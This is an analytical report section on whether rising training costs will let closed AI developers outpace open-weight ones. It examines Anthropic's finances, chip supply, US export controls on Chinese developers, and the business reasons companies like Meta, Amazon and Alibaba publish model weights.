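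If a developer spends a constant share of its revenue on compute, its compute spending grows at the same rate as its revenue. For that spending to grow fourfold a year, revenue must grow about 41% every quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This was a sharp slowdown, but 47% a quarter still compounds to more than fourfold a year.

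More recent figures suggest slower growth. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, an increase of about 23% in three months, or 2.3-fold a year. At that pace, Anthropic could not raise compute spending fourfold a year from revenue alone. One quarter is weak evidence, though. Mowshowitz noted claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter and thought growth was probably picking up again in the fourth.

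Competition can also weaken the loop. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively, and Sacra also lists Chinese open-weight models among the sources of pressure. If an open-weight model is good enough for a large share of ordinary work, even without matching the best closed model, closed developers have to charge less for that work and have less left to spend on the next model.

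### How long investors and lenders can pay

A developer that wants to grow faster than its revenue needs outside money, which has been plentiful so far. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its November share sale and an accompanying private placement raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Roughly $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, based on share counts announced by Anthropic (2026). The company could therefore pay the $69.8 billion due in the first year of its commitments more than three times over. Investors became somewhat less generous in the autumn. The sale valued Anthropic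 at about $1.5 trillion, down from an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and OpenAI lowered its own target to $1.25 trillion.

Whether Anthropic can pay for the years after that depends on its customers. Its existing commitments average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To keep earning $1.72 per dollar of compute, it would need about $200 billion of annual revenue, two and a half times the October rate. If revenue keeps growing 23% a quarter, Anthropic will get there in a little over a year. At 5% a quarter it would take almost five years, too late for most of those payments. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has said about planning that small changes in monthly growth lead to "very, very different outcomes" one or two years out. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that the commitments are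 fixed while customers can leave at any time. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The companies that build the data centers are also financially stretched. Capital spending on AI by the largest cloud companies was heading for nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). In June Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep expanding. In November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to financial risks, though it did not forecast that lenders would stop.

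Much of this money also circulates between AI developers and their cloud suppliers. Google has pledged to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and Amazon up to $33 billion, while Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion for cloud computing over a decade and Google about $121 billion. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Google and Amazon would lose money as both investors and cloud providers, and might have less to spend on new data centers.

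Epoch AI argued in August, from a case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing. That seems right for 2027 but much harder to believe for 2028 and later. If spending quadruples each year from an annual rate of $40 billion, it will reach $160 billion in autumn 2027 and $640 billion in autumn 2028. A single company would then be spending nearly as much as all the big cloud companies did in 2026. Growth will have to slow unless AI is transforming the whole economy by then.

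### How many chips there are to buy

The supply of AI chips also limits how much computing power developers can buy. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. At least one supplier was speeding up. The total computing power of Google's own chips shipped through Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights*.

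Training compute is growing fivefold a year, twice as fast as the supply of new computing power, so the largest runs need a share of that supply that doubles every year. This can continue for a while, because most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, and frontier developers can outbid the other users. But once they hold most of the supply, their compute can't grow faster than the supply does. Factories could in principle increase production faster, but with AI capital expenditure already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thinks a marked acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

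In the short run, scarce computing probably helps the richest developers. Anthropic could spend $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in a quarter and still roughly break even. A smaller developer that rents chips in the same market also pays the higher prices and may have to train less.

### If spending levelled off

The effects of a slowdown would take time to appear. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity opening in 2028 is already under construction or contract. Closed developers would have to pay for the computing they had ordered even if customer demand stopped growing. For a while, they could use chips meant for serving customers to train larger models than planned.

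After that, the effect on open-weight models would depend on whose spending levelled off. If closed developers' budgets stopped growing while an open-weight developer with a tenth of their budget doubled its spending every year, it would catch up in a little over three years, and training costs would no longer be a reason to expect a growing lag. If both groups slowed down equally, the compute ratio would stay the same. The ratio could even rise if investors pulled back from the whole industry, since Anthropic has enough cash to last through several bad years and a developer that depends on each new funding round does not. Open-weight developers would then fall behind for lack of funding, even though training costs had stopped rising.

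## Whether Chinese open-weight developers can keep pace in money and chips

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so whether open-weight developers can afford to train frontier models depends largely on four of them: Alibaba (which develops the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. According to the available figures, they spend far less than the American closed developers. By the end of 2026, however, chips had come to limit at least Alibaba and Moonshot more than money did, because American law restricts which chips Chinese companies may buy or rent. A shortage caused by export controls is not evidence for the argument, which is about cost.

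### What the four companies spend

Alibaba, an online retailer and cloud company, is by far the largest of the four, with revenue of about $40 billion a quarter. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), 60% more than a year earlier, according to Eastmoney's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). It had spent 67.8 billion yuan the quarter before, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Alibaba had earlier promised to invest 380 billion yuan over three years, and it is now spending at nearly twice that rate.

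This is a strain even for Alibaba. In the second quarter, its capital spending rose 75% and its profit fell 76%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In August, the company sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI. In the third quarter, its capital spending exceeded the cash from its operations by 34.5 billion yuan.

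Alphabet, which also runs a large cloud business, planned capital expenditure for 2026 of about five times what Alibaba would spend in a year at the rate of its last two quarters. But capital expenditure includes servers for cloud customers, so it is a poor guide to what Alibaba spends on Qwen. The segment of Alibaba's accounts that combines the model lab with the Qwen apps for consumers and offices is a better guide. In the third quarter, this segment had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion yuan, which implies costs of about 14.9 billion yuan ($2.2 billion). Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute alone in the same quarter.

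The same calculation gives costs of 6.4 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2025, so Alibaba's costs grew about 2.3-fold in a year. On this rough comparison, compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI grew faster. The figures for all three companies include the cost of serving users, and 饶 notes that serving the Qwen app was one reason for Alibaba's larger loss. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the companies' research budgets have changed.

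Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in the year to June 2025. OpenAI spent about 23 times as much in 2024 and was heading for about 42 times as much in 2025. Z.ai's listing documents also give its 2024 revenue, about 312 million yuan ($43 million), so its research compute cost several times what its customers paid it, and investors had to cover the difference. Anthropic, by contrast, earns more from its customers than it spends on compute.

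Moonshot and DeepSeek are harder to assess from outside. DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.6 million, covers only one final training run in 2024. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, and the size of Moonshot's models gives some idea of its ambitions. The table compares the four companies with Anthropic. The figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they allow only order-of-magnitude comparisons. Dashes mark missing figures.

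| Company | Revenue | Spending | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (AI labs and apps only) | $0.7 billion, third quarter of 2026 | About $2.2 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Qwen4-Max | – |
| Z.ai | $43 million, 2024 | $216 million on R&D compute, July 2024 – June 2025 | GLM-5.4 | 750 billion |
| Moonshot | – | – | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek | – | $5.6 million on one final run, 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion |
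| Anthropic | $17.0 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion on compute, third quarter of 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | – |

### When customers and research need the same chips

At the Beijing summit in January 2026 where Tang Jie said that the gap with the United States may be growing, Lin Junyang of Alibaba said that Chinese teams needed most of their computing power just to meet existing demand. American companies such as OpenAI, he said, could put a great deal of theirs into next-generation research. If Lin was right, the American lead in computing power was proportionally larger for research than overall.

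Moonshot ran into the same problem in July. It released Kimi K3 mid-month and stopped accepting new subscribers within days. The company said demand had come "close to the limits of our current capacity" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Existing subscribers kept their access, and Moonshot promised to reopen in batches as it added chips. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models.

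K3's size explains part of the trouble. At one byte per weight, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, the entire memory of 35 H100 chips. A company needs that many chips just to hold one copy of the model, and it needs many copies to serve a large number of users.

Turning away paying customers is a sign of too few chips more than too little money, though it is not proof, since any company can underestimate demand and new capacity takes time to arrange. But when Anthropic ran short, it bought expensive short-term computing capacity. Moonshot had far less money to do that and fewer places where it could legally get the chips.

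### Getting chips that American law restricts

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has widened the controls several times since. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first version of the rules. The government later restricted those too. Chinese developers have kept using Nvidia's best chips, partly through smuggling and partly by renting them in other countries.

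*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, SemiAnalysis, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Some of its evidence comes from public trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. China classifies imports by where they were made, while Taiwan classifies exports by where it ships them, so a Taiwanese-made server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

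Ordinary servers, which are legal to export, make up some of that difference. But the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000–450,000 on average, far too much for ordinary servers. The trade data are good evidence that a lot of AI hardware gets through, but they don't establish the total, for which SemiAnalysis also relies on private sources. If 1.5 gigawatts is right, the total for all Chinese companies is about one and a half times the capacity of the New Carlisle, Indiana, site that Anthropic uses.

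Chinese companies that could not legally buy leading Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. Alibaba also seems to have rented chips this way. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia.

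K3 made this arrangement a political issue. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reported that by late July, Moonshot faced allegations that it had used export-controlled Nvidia hardware while developing the model and had improperly extracted capabilities from American models. Using controlled chips was not necessarily illegal, because the controls covered shipping them to China but did not clearly cover renting them elsewhere. In August, an American agency was still working out how Chinese companies "legally rent" chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

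### The rule of November 19, 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centers to get around the limits on physical shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes how the rule works.

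Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a foreign data center now needs a license if they know that the site will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies if either the customer or its parent company is headquartered there, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary. Chips already abroad are covered too if their owner later starts renting that much computing to Chinese customers. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

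"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Cornelißen puts this at about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. With 750 H100s, a developer could train a good 2024 model such as DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, in about five months. Models near the 2026 frontier would be out of reach, since repeating the largest known run, Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours, would take 37 years.

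Renting 750 chips in each of twenty data centers would not solve the problem, because the chips in a training run exchange data constantly and the rule adds up the capacity of data centers that share work over a network. Serving customers is easier to divide, since each copy of a model can run on its own. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond by training in China and serving users from abroad, according to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). They would then keep the large clusters in China and rent small blocks of chips elsewhere.

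Data centers that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had already delayed or cancelled by early December. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had put loans for such projects on hold.

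Some of that capacity may go to the closed developers, since data centers in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The rule is not the only possible cause of this 7% drop, but rental prices should fall if Chinese demand is leaving the market. The compute ratio would then rise because closed developers would have more compute and Chinese developers would have less.

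The rule still has gaps. SemiAnalysis points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from China. The rule does not affect smuggled chips, and the government could grant licenses freely. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the rule about past rentals contestable, so the legal status of those rentals is also unsettled.

### The delays that Reuters reported

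On November 26, a week after the rule took effect, Reuters published the most specific account so far of what Chinese developers expect. The story, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), relies on anonymous sources familiar with the companies.

Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months, but it expects to take twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so that loss would delay Kimi K4 from January 2027 to around the middle of the year. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents chips abroad for training, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). It has been trying harder to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. European capacity will help only to a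 limited extent because the licensing rule applies there too.

Z.ai has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. It then aimed to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but one person said the computing restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot immediately responded to Reuters.

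The chip rule, which headlines linked to these delays, explains Moonshot's better than Z.ai's. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was planned for November, so it was probably behind schedule well before November 19. One source partly attributed that first delay to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The rule explains only why GLM-5.5 might be delayed again. Moonshot's twelve-month delay is a worst-case forecast, and in early December the licensing deadline was still more than two months away.

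Even so, losing half a year would be serious for a company whose best model was 93 days behind on December 3. The Information went further, with a headline about a "dire future" for Chinese AI companies.

### Chinese chips, smaller models and better training

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more optimistic, telling investors on November 19 that domestic computing power "is developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*. Alibaba designs its own AI chips through a subsidiary, T-Head. In August it introduced a cluster of T-Head's M890 chips that can run models of more than 2 trillion parameters, and it plans to start selling the next chip, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027.

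Wu's forecasts suggest that these chips won't fully replace Nvidia's for some time. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 53% in the third quarter, but Wu expects growth to slow to 30–45% next year, citing the new export rules and uncertain supply. Alibaba may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032, and expects its additional AI computing after 2027 to come mainly from T-Head, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). The target was already very ambitious, since Alibaba's current spending would buy less than one gigawatt a year at Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion a gigawatt.

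Other Chinese developers are making the same switch. Z.ai has turned on part of its own data center, which uses Chinese chips, so it depends less than Moonshot on what it can rent abroad. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to chips from Huawei, China's best-known maker of AI chips. But running a finished model is much easier than training one. It takes far fewer chips at once, and a failure interrupts one customer's request instead of a weeks-long job running on thousands of chips. DeepSeek's adaptation of V4 is therefore good evidence that China can run its models without Nvidia chips, but much weaker evidence that it can train the next generation without them.

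A developer can also try to get by with less computing. On November 23 Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. If so, it needs roughly a quarter of the memory of Kimi K3 to do similar work. But this is the company's own claim, about a model it released while its flagship was late. Parameter count is also a crude measure of quality, because two models with 3 trillion parameters can differ greatly. Ten days later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model in Raschka's comparison.

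Moonshot's record is better evidence that progress does not depend only on chips. Yu described the company's computing resources as comparatively limited, yet K3 came close to the leading American models. Gizmodo's *China Just Dropped Another Bomb on America's Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that, by Moonshot's own account, K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) traces K3 to months of work on model architecture and training methods, which Moonshot's chief executive had described in a talk in March. Less than four months after K3, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

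*Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that K3's success had revived doubts about Silicon Valley's expensive strategy, although analysts still expected demand for computing to rise. But Moonshot developed both K3 and K3.1 Pro while it could still rent Nvidia chips abroad. It released K3.1 Pro on November 4, fifteen days before the rule took effect, so we can't judge from either model how well Moonshot will do without those chips.

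### Separating cost from policy

Chips can limit Chinese developers even when they have enough money. If an investor had given Moonshot $10 billion in December 2026, the company still could not have rented more than about 750 H100s at one foreign site from a supplier without a license. It could have ordered Chinese chips, but it would have competed with Alibaba, Z.ai and other Chinese companies for a limited supply. Alibaba is a clearer example because it had just raised about $10 billion when it lowered its plans, and Wu gave changes in computing policy around the world as the reason.

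Money would matter more if the controls disappeared. Alibaba could then buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, but Alphabet's budget would still be about five times as large. Z.ai would still be spending far more on research than it earned. Wu expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and does not expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028. Lambert could therefore still be right that Chinese open-weight developers will run into funding trouble, but the delays Reuters reported are not an example of it.

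Export controls also reduce how much computing Chinese companies can buy with their budgets, because smugglers add a margin and domestic chips do less work for the money. Suppose a Chinese developer has a tenth of its American rival's budget and pays twice as much per operation. It would then have a twentieth of its rival's compute. Most of that disadvantage would still come from the budget, which accounts for a factor of ten, compared with a factor of two for the controls.

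Rising compute needs make the controls more effective. When a good model needed no more compute than DeepSeek-V3, a limit of 750 H100s would have slowed a Chinese developer by a few months. At the scale of Grok 4, the same limit rules out training altogether. The argument's first premise is part of the reason the November rule hurts Chinese developers, even though the rule has nothing to do with what they can afford.

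Policy can also change much faster than costs. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the system. The November rule is an interim one, open to public comment until January 19, 2027. An American or European open-weight developer would face the same training costs but none of these chip restrictions.

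If Chinese open-weight models fall further behind in 2027, no one will be able to tell from the lag alone whether cost or policy was responsible. The record up to November 2026 is somewhat better evidence of the effect of cost, but export controls were in force throughout its last four years. Those controls made the lag longer than budgets alone would have, unless they pushed Chinese developers to find efficiencies they would otherwise have missed.

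## Why companies give away expensive models and whether rising costs will stop them

The argument's third premise is that companies able to pay for frontier training will not give away the resulting models. This is true of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which keep their best models closed. But other rich companies publish weights. Meta released the weights of a large model in October 2026, and Amazon did the same on December 1. Whether rising costs will stop such releases depends on what the companies get in return.

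### The arithmetic of a release

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't charge much for access, because other hosts compete on price, but it may benefit in other ways. A cloud company can rent out more servers, a chipmaker can sell more chips, and an advertising company may get cheaper software for its own apps because outsiders improve it for free. A well-known open model also helps the developer's reputation and hiring. A release makes financial sense if these gains, plus whatever the open model still earns, exceed the revenue from keeping it closed.

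The training bill isn't part of this comparison, because the company has to pay it either way. Here is an invented example in millions of dollars, where income includes any gain that the release brings to the company's other business:

| | Training bill | Income if released | Income if kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 200 | 450 | 300 |
| Same model, higher bill | 600 | 450 | 300 |
| Better model, higher bill | 600 | 600 | 900 |

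The company makes $250 million by releasing the first model and $100 million by keeping it closed. If the same model had cost $600 million to train, the company would lose money either way, but it would lose less by releasing it. A sensible company would not have started that run, because it would spend $600 million only on a model that could bring in at least that much, such as the one in the last row. That model breaks even if the company releases it and makes $300 million if the company keeps it closed.

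Higher training costs give a company no reason to close a model it has already trained, but they raise the income it must expect before it starts the next run. If most of that income has to come from customers paying for access, the company will want to keep the new model closed.

A company with a large enough business elsewhere can escape this. Meta's revenue for 2026 should be about $256 billion, based on the results and forecast in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). One percent of that is about $2.6 billion, more than the $1.7 billion that the largest training run of late 2026 might cost if past growth continued. But Meta would get most of a good model's benefits for Facebook and Instagram without publishing the weights, so only the extra gain from publishing them counts in favor of a release.

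### Zuckerberg's reasons and his conditions

Meta is the best test of whether rising costs will stop companies from giving models away, because it has published weights, stopped and started again while its spending rose steeply. In April 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whether he would open-source a model that had cost $10 billion. Zuckerberg answered, "As long as it's helping us then yeah".

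His main example of such help was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centers. Other companies adopted the designs, suppliers made the parts in larger volumes, and the lower prices saved Meta billions of dollars. Zuckerberg expected to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, so if outsiders found a way to run Meta's models 10% more cheaply, the company could save billions more. He also thought Meta would lose little by publishing its models, as long as others offered competitive ones.

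Zuckerberg's other big reason was independence. Apple had repeatedly stopped Meta from launching features on the iPhone, and he didn't want a few owners of closed models to have the same power over AI products. This is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but a weaker one for publishing it. He argued that other developers also dislike gatekeepers and would build tools around an open model, and that Meta could then use those tools.

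Selling access mattered much less. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue", and contrasted Meta with closed providers on this point (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Meta did take a percentage of the revenue of the companies that hosted Llama, according to a court filing described in *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025). But Abhishek Nagaraj, who teaches at Berkeley's business school, told Fortune (2024) that giving Llama away was "hard to justify" in purely economic terms.

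Zuckerberg also told Patel when Meta might stop giving away its models. He said Meta publishes infrastructure but not Instagram's code, because Instagram is the product. If the model itself became more of the product, he said, publishing it would be a "trickier economic calculation". In 2024 he didn't think Meta was in that position.

### From Llama 4 to a closed Muse Spark

Meta released the first Llama 4 models in April 2025, and they disappointed many people. Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again that month and pointed out that Llama 4 Maverick was only 35th on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. Meta then set up a new group, Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang from the data company Scale AI to lead its model development.

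In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model. However, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (Axios, 2026) reported on the day of the launch that Meta planned to release a version under an open-source license, and Quartz (2026) said Meta hoped to open future versions.

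Meanwhile, Meta was starting to sell its models. In July it introduced a paid tier for developers, according to *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1* (Hutchinson, 2026). In September it launched a personal agent, also named Muse, with a free tier and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month. Wang told Axios that the subscriptions help cover the cost of computing for heavy users (*Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). The model had become more of a product, the condition Zuckerberg had named two years earlier.

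These sales are still tiny compared with advertising. Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other apps brought in more than 99% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. So when Meta closes a model, it is mostly protecting a business it hopes to build.

### The return to open weights, and its terms

In September 2026 Mozilla wrote that "a major US lab returned to open weights" in the six weeks since the first draft of its report, but did not name the lab. It almost certainly meant Meta. On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Thinking Machines Lab also released an open-weight model that summer, but it was a new company and so was not returning to the practice.

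Zuckerberg published a long essay with the release. According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, the essay argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that the United States needs open models that can beat China's. It also asked Washington to remove hurdles that hold back American open models. Nolan suggests two more self-interested motives: Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness gives it a political argument for government support. The first motive follows from the arithmetic above, since a company that is behind gives up less revenue by publishing its models. The Daily Upside similarly argued that openness may suit Meta's business better than its rivals'.

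Meta released the promised weights on October 15. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Meta based it on Muse Spark 1.2 and added safety training, because people who run the model themselves don't have the protections built into Meta's own services.

Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but Muse Spark Open has a new one with more conditions. Developers can adapt Muse Spark Open and build it into their own software for free, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). They have to label the product "Built with Muse Spark Open", and they can't use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement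 with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million in twelve months.

Llama's terms were looser for mid-sized hosts. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* required a separate license only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which very few companies have. Many hosting companies could pass the new threshold of $20 million in revenue. This threshold lets Meta claim part of the income that a developer normally loses by publishing weights, which makes a release cheaper for Meta.

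Meta offers cheaper access to developers who share their usage data, because data from real work is valuable for training the next model. The investor Tomasz Tunguz puts the discount at $1.24 per million tokens, or about $12 a month for someone who uses 10 million tokens in that time. He thinks this trade solves the business model for American open source. But many corporate contracts forbid training on customer data, and Meta gets no data from people who download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

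### What Meta still keeps, and whether cost explains it

When Meta published Muse Spark Open, it had already launched a better model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Wang said Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret. Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in Meta's third-quarter results, published a week after the release (Meta, 2026).

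The premise therefore holds only partly for Meta, which keeps its best model closed and gives away the previous one. In August it promised to release the weights of its best available model, but two months later that model had become its second best.

Meta has reason to look for new income. It told investors in late 2024 that its capital spending that year could reach $40 billion, and its forecast for 2026 is $135–145 billion. Third-quarter capital spending nearly doubled from a year earlier to $34.9 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*), about $2.1 billion more than the cash from Meta's operations. Its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%, but would have been about 35% without a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general.

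Even so, high costs alone don't explain when Meta has been open or closed. Its capital spending more than tripled between 2024 and 2026, and it published large models in both years. Its most closed period began after Llama 4 disappointed and a new team took over. Safety may also be part of the explanation. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta has given its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. If the board ever blocks a release, it will be because of the model's capabilities rather than its cost.

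European law may have encouraged Meta a little. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. The exemption fits Glimmer better than Muse Spark Open, whose license forbids some uses and whose size makes a finding of systemic risk more likely.

### Companies with chips, clouds or services to sell

Amazon's motive is clearer than Meta's, although it has to be inferred from the company's business. Its Ergo model has about 1.1 trillion parameters and, by Raschka's comparison, became the best American open-weight model when its weights came out on December 1. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock resells models from many developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so Amazon earns money whichever model customers choose. The Next Web reported that Amazon's own Trainium chips do most of Bedrock's computing. A good free model can attract customers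 to both Bedrock and Trainium. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so it profits from leading closed models even when its own models trail them.

Ergo was well behind the best closed models, which limited what Amazon could have charged for it. Amazon hopes to have a leading model by about mid-2027. If it succeeds, it will be much more tempted to keep that model closed.

Nvidia probably has the most durable reason to publish weights. It earns money when anyone trains or runs a model on its chips, but its largest customers are trying to rely less on them. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Smaller companies that run open-weight models can't do that, so Nvidia benefits when there are more of these companies. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra model serves this purpose even if customers choose another open model, as long as they run it on Nvidia hardware.

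Rising training costs are also less of a problem for Nvidia than for anyone else. AI chips are the largest part of the cost of a training run, and Nvidia gets them at cost, while everyone else also pays Nvidia's profit margin. (When chips are scarce, though, each one Nvidia uses is one it can't sell.) Nvidia could therefore afford to train a frontier model. But it doesn't need the best model to sell chips, and a model that competed too well with OpenAI's or Anthropic's would annoy important customers.

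OpenAI and Google publish weights only of models that pose little threat to their own paid services. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Google's Gemma series are much smaller than GPT and Gemini, and Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* places these open models somewhat behind the leading Chinese ones. They are cheap to train by frontier standards and help attract developers. Rising frontier training costs are unlikely to make either company stop releasing them, but these models don't keep open weights near the frontier.

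Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, released its Inkling model in July 2026. The company sells Tinker, a service that customers use to train open-weight models further for their own purposes, so a strong open model gives them something to work on. Unlike Meta or Amazon, it has no large older business to pay for the next training run, so it has to raise the money from investors or earn it from Tinker.

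### Alibaba and the Chinese start-ups

Alibaba divides its models much as Meta does. It publishes many Qwen models, and Riley lists Qwen3.8 among the Chinese open models that beat Muse Spark Open on a coding test. The top tier, Qwen Max, has generally been available only through Alibaba's services. The open models attract developers, who then have to pay Alibaba if they want the best version. Alderson observes that Alibaba has increasingly released other models first, or only, through its paid interface.

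This practice is older than Alibaba's spending boom. Alibaba kept Qwen2.5-Max closed in January 2025, a month before it announced its 380-billion-yuan investment plan. Its heavy AI losses therefore can't explain why it started closing models, though they may explain why it now closes more of them.

Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have published the weights of their flagship models, which is harder to explain economically. They sell little besides models, so they should have the strongest incentive to keep the weights private. One likely reason for publishing is that many foreign companies won't send their data to a Chinese service but will run a Chinese model on servers they trust. Without published weights, the developers might earn nothing from these customers and have less influence and prestige.

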